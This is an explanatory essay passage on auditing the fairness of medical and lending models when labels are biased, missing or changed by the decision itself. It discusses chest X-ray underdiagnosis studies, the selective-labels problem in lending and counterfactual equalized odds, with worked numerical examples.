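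The hypothetical hospital shows how checking only recorded positives can hide a model's unfairness. Suppose doctors record every mild case in group 2 as healthy, and a model trained on the records learns to do the same. It refers 90% of group 2's severe cases and 20% of its mild ones, so its actual true positive rate is 55%, compared with 70% in group 1. But because the records list only group 2's severe cases as ill, the recorded rate is 90%. Group 2 would appear to do 20 points better than group 1 when it actually does 15 points worse.

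The study fits less well with the opposite worry, that a fair model could look unfair. A model that correctly spotted illnesses doctors had missed would seem to raise more false alarms in the underdiagnosed groups, but Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found fewer false alarms in those groups.

Bernhardt and colleagues also argued that blaming the model for the gap requires assuming that the test labels are largely correct. The training labels come from the same source, so they must be largely correct too, and then the model had no biased labels to learn from. This is a strong objection to the claim that the model amplified doctors' bias. But patients still have reason to worry, because if the labels are correct, the model really does miss more illness in some groups, whatever the reason.

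A second critique, *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias* (Mukherjee, Shen and colleagues, 2022), also emphasized differences between the groups. Seyyed-Kalantari's team published a joint reply to both critiques in the same journal, *Nature Medicine*. The 2021 paper had already acknowledged that its labels came from clinical records and might contain the bias the model showed. It had also argued that equal underdiagnosis rates are desirable even when disease is rarer in one group, because a patient whose illness the model misses is worse off however common the disease is in their group.

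The two sides disagreed more about remedies. Bernhardt and colleagues listed separate cutoffs for each group among the ways to correct for differences in population and disease rates. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues objected that cutoffs for small groups are unreliable, that the number of cutoffs grows exponentially with the number of characteristics, and that people do not report their race consistently. They also warned that cutoffs that equalize missed illness could create large gaps in false alarms.

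### What later X-ray studies found

Two members of the original team, Haoran Zhang and Marzyeh Ghassemi, soon investigated the cause of the gaps. In *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022) again found more missed illness and fewer false alarms among Black patients than white patients in the Boston data. But the groups did not differ significantly in area under the ROC curve or calibration error. This suggests that the model separates ill from healthy patients about equally well in both groups, and that the shared cutoff falls at different points on their ROC curves.

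They also tested nine training methods, and none did better for the worst-off group than simply balancing the number of images from each group. The methods that aimed at equalized odds reached it only by making the model worse for every group, so the levelling-down objection applies in this setting.

The labels turned out to be poor. A program had extracted them from radiologists' written reports, and earlier tests had compared its "no finding" label with radiologists' own labels. Its F1 score, which combines false and missed detections and is 100% for a perfect labeller, was 76.9% on the Stanford data and 54.3% on the Boston data. Zhang and colleagues recruited a radiologist to relabel 1,200 Boston reports that the program had marked "no finding", because patients whose illness it had missed would be in that group.

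Negatives mislabeled as positive matter more for equal opportunity, and there is evidence of this error too. *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (2026) compares labels for about 650 X-rays. People who looked at the images and resolved their disagreements marked 121 of them "no finding". Two people who worked from the written reports marked only 16 and 20. At least 101 X-rays are therefore abnormal according to the report but clear according to the image. If the images are the better guide, a model that correctly calls those X-rays clear is counted as missing an illness. We can't tell from these figures whether this happens more in some groups than in others, which would distort a comparison between them.

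*From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) found that radiologists disagreed about labels at low and similar rates across groups, apart from a larger difference by age, and concluded that label noise is probably not a major cause of the gaps. However, disagreement rates do not capture mistakes that radiologists share, such as all overlooking the same signs in the same patients.

Glocker and colleagues resampled the test patients so that the groups had similar ages and disease rates, which shrank some of the differences in error rates. *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography*, a review, reports that the same group measured performance as the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. This was 7% to 8% lower than average for women on "no finding" and 11% to 12% lower for Black patients on pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). William Lotter reduced a racial gap in missed illness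 by setting a separate cutoff for each radiograph view (the angle of the X-ray). His method applies the same cutoff to everyone with the same view, so it avoids most of the objections to cutoffs by race.

*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (August 2026) summarizes these results and compares patients within the same hospital, view and age band across several models. It attributes the differences to one shared cutoff.

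The gaps have not gone away. In the Boston data, Yang and colleagues found that rates of missed illness differed by about 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40. *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?* (2026) audits rare findings, where each group has few positives. It measures missed findings among recorded positives and treats the available labels and group data as limiting what any audit can claim. One of its two datasets has no information on race or insurance, so the paper does not report gaps by either.

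The evidence now favours the critics on the cause, since much of the racial gap seems to come from differences between patients and from using the same cutoff for everyone. But it also supports Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues on the practical risk, because a clinic that used such a model with one cutoff would still miss illness more often in some groups. The true size of the gap is uncertain because the recorded positives probably include some healthy patients and may leave out many mild cases.

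### Labels that exist only for people who were approved

A lender has no labels for the people it refused. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, prove that if a lender measures equal opportunity only on the people it accepted, the gap between groups is always zero. Everyone in that sample who repaid had received a loan, so the true positive rate is 100% in every group, no matter how many people the lender refused who would have repaid.

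A natural remedy is to train a model on past borrowers and use it to fill in the missing labels. Valdrighi and colleagues show how the model's mistakes feed into the audit. In each group:

observed true positive rate = true positive rate × (1 − r × e/b)

Here r is the share of applicants the lender refused and b is the base rate after filling in the labels. The prediction error e is the predicted share of repayers among refused applicants minus the actual share.

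In the original lending example, the lender refused 550 of group 2's applicants, 150 of whom would have repaid. Suppose the model predicts that only 50 would have. Then r is 0.55, e is −100/550 and b is 0.4, and the formula gives a true positive rate of 87.5% instead of the actual 70%. This is the 350 approved repayers divided by the 400 repayers the lender has observed or predicted. If the model is accurate for group 1, whose true positive rate is 90%, the gap between the groups appears to shrink from 20 points to 2.5.

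The danger grows when a system learns to close the observed gap, because it can do so by predicting that the people it refuses would have defaulted, which changes nothing for them. Valdrighi and colleagues derive conditions that rule this out. To guarantee an actual gap of at most 5 points, for example, the observed gap and the distortion from the filled-in labels must each be at most 2.5 points. The limits are tighter when the model overestimates how many refused applicants would repay.

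Nobody can check the second condition directly, since it depends on refused applicants' outcomes, which aren't observed. Valdrighi and colleagues estimate it from people the lender accepted under its current or earlier policies, giving more weight to borrowers whose features are common among the applicants the lender now refuses. Their learning algorithm also rewards the lender for accepting some applicants it would otherwise refuse, so that the data includes such borrowers. In simulations built partly from real data, the algorithm came close to the fairness and performance of a system that had every label.

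The method assumes that past decisions depended only on the recorded features and group. If loan officers also relied on their impressions of applicants, borrowers will be more reliable than refused applicants with the same file, and reweighting the files will not correct for this difference.

### Labels that the decision itself changes

In medicine, the decision can also change the label. Suppose the hospital now uses its rule to choose patients for a preventive treatment. In each group, 500 of the 1,000 patients would deteriorate without treatment, and the rule selects 400 of these and 100 others. The treatment prevents deterioration in half of those 400 patients in group 1 and in three quarters of them in group 2. The hospital then records who deteriorated.

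| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Would deteriorate without treatment | 500 | 500 |
| Of these, not selected | 100 | 100 |
| Selected, but deteriorated anyway | 200 | 100 |
| Recorded as deteriorating | 300 | 200 |
| False negative rate from the records | 33% | 50% |
| False negative rate by untreated outcome | 20% | 20% |

The hospital selects patients equally well in both groups, but the treatment works better in group 2. Each success removes a correctly selected patient from the recorded positives, which makes the selection rule look worse. An auditor who uses the records would therefore wrongly conclude that the hospital neglects group 2.

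Amanda Coston and colleagues proposed in 2020 that auditors define error rates by potential outcomes, meaning what would happen to a person under each decision. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, set out the resulting criterion, which they call counterfactual equalized odds. Write Y(0) for the outcome without the intervention and Y(1) for the outcome with it. For the hospital, the matching version of equal opportunity is:

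P(D=0 | Y(0)=1, A=1) = P(D=0 | Y(0)=1, A=2)

Among people who would deteriorate if left alone, the share whom the hospital leaves alone must be the same in both groups.

Which potential outcome to use depends on why people have a claim to a positive decision. For medical treatment it is Y(0), the outcome without treatment, because patients need help if they would otherwise deteriorate. For a loan it is Y(1), the outcome with the loan, because an applicant's claim rests on what they would do with the money. Nilforoshan and colleagues also use Y(1) for college admissions, where it represents whether an applicant would graduate if admitted. A rejected applicant may graduate from another college, so Y(0) is not always zero.

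Even the untreated outcome may define the claim to treatment too broadly. Of the 500 patients in each group who would deteriorate, the treatment can help only 250 in group 1 and 375 in group 2. If only patients whom it would help have a claim to it, the auditor should compare people with the same Y(0) and Y(1). Kosuke Imai and Zhichao Jiang proposed such a criterion, principal fairness, which Nilforoshan and colleagues describe. It is harder to apply because nobody observes both outcomes for the same person.

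The hospital observes Y(0) only for untreated patients. It can estimate Y(0) for treated patients from untreated patients with similar records, provided that the records contain everything that influenced both treatment and outcome. If doctors also treated people because they looked unwell in ways the records do not show, the untreated patients will be healthier than their records suggest, and the estimate will understate how many treated patients needed help.

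Nilforoshan and colleagues object to using these criteria as design rules. Like Corbett-Davies and Goel, they prove that a college with two aims (graduation and diversity) could almost always do better on both without the constraint. They also note that admitting applicants by lottery satisfies the criterion. Their proof concerns a college that builds its policy around the constraint, so it does not apply to the narrower use in the hospital example, where the counterfactual rates show that an apparent gap comes from the treatment's success.
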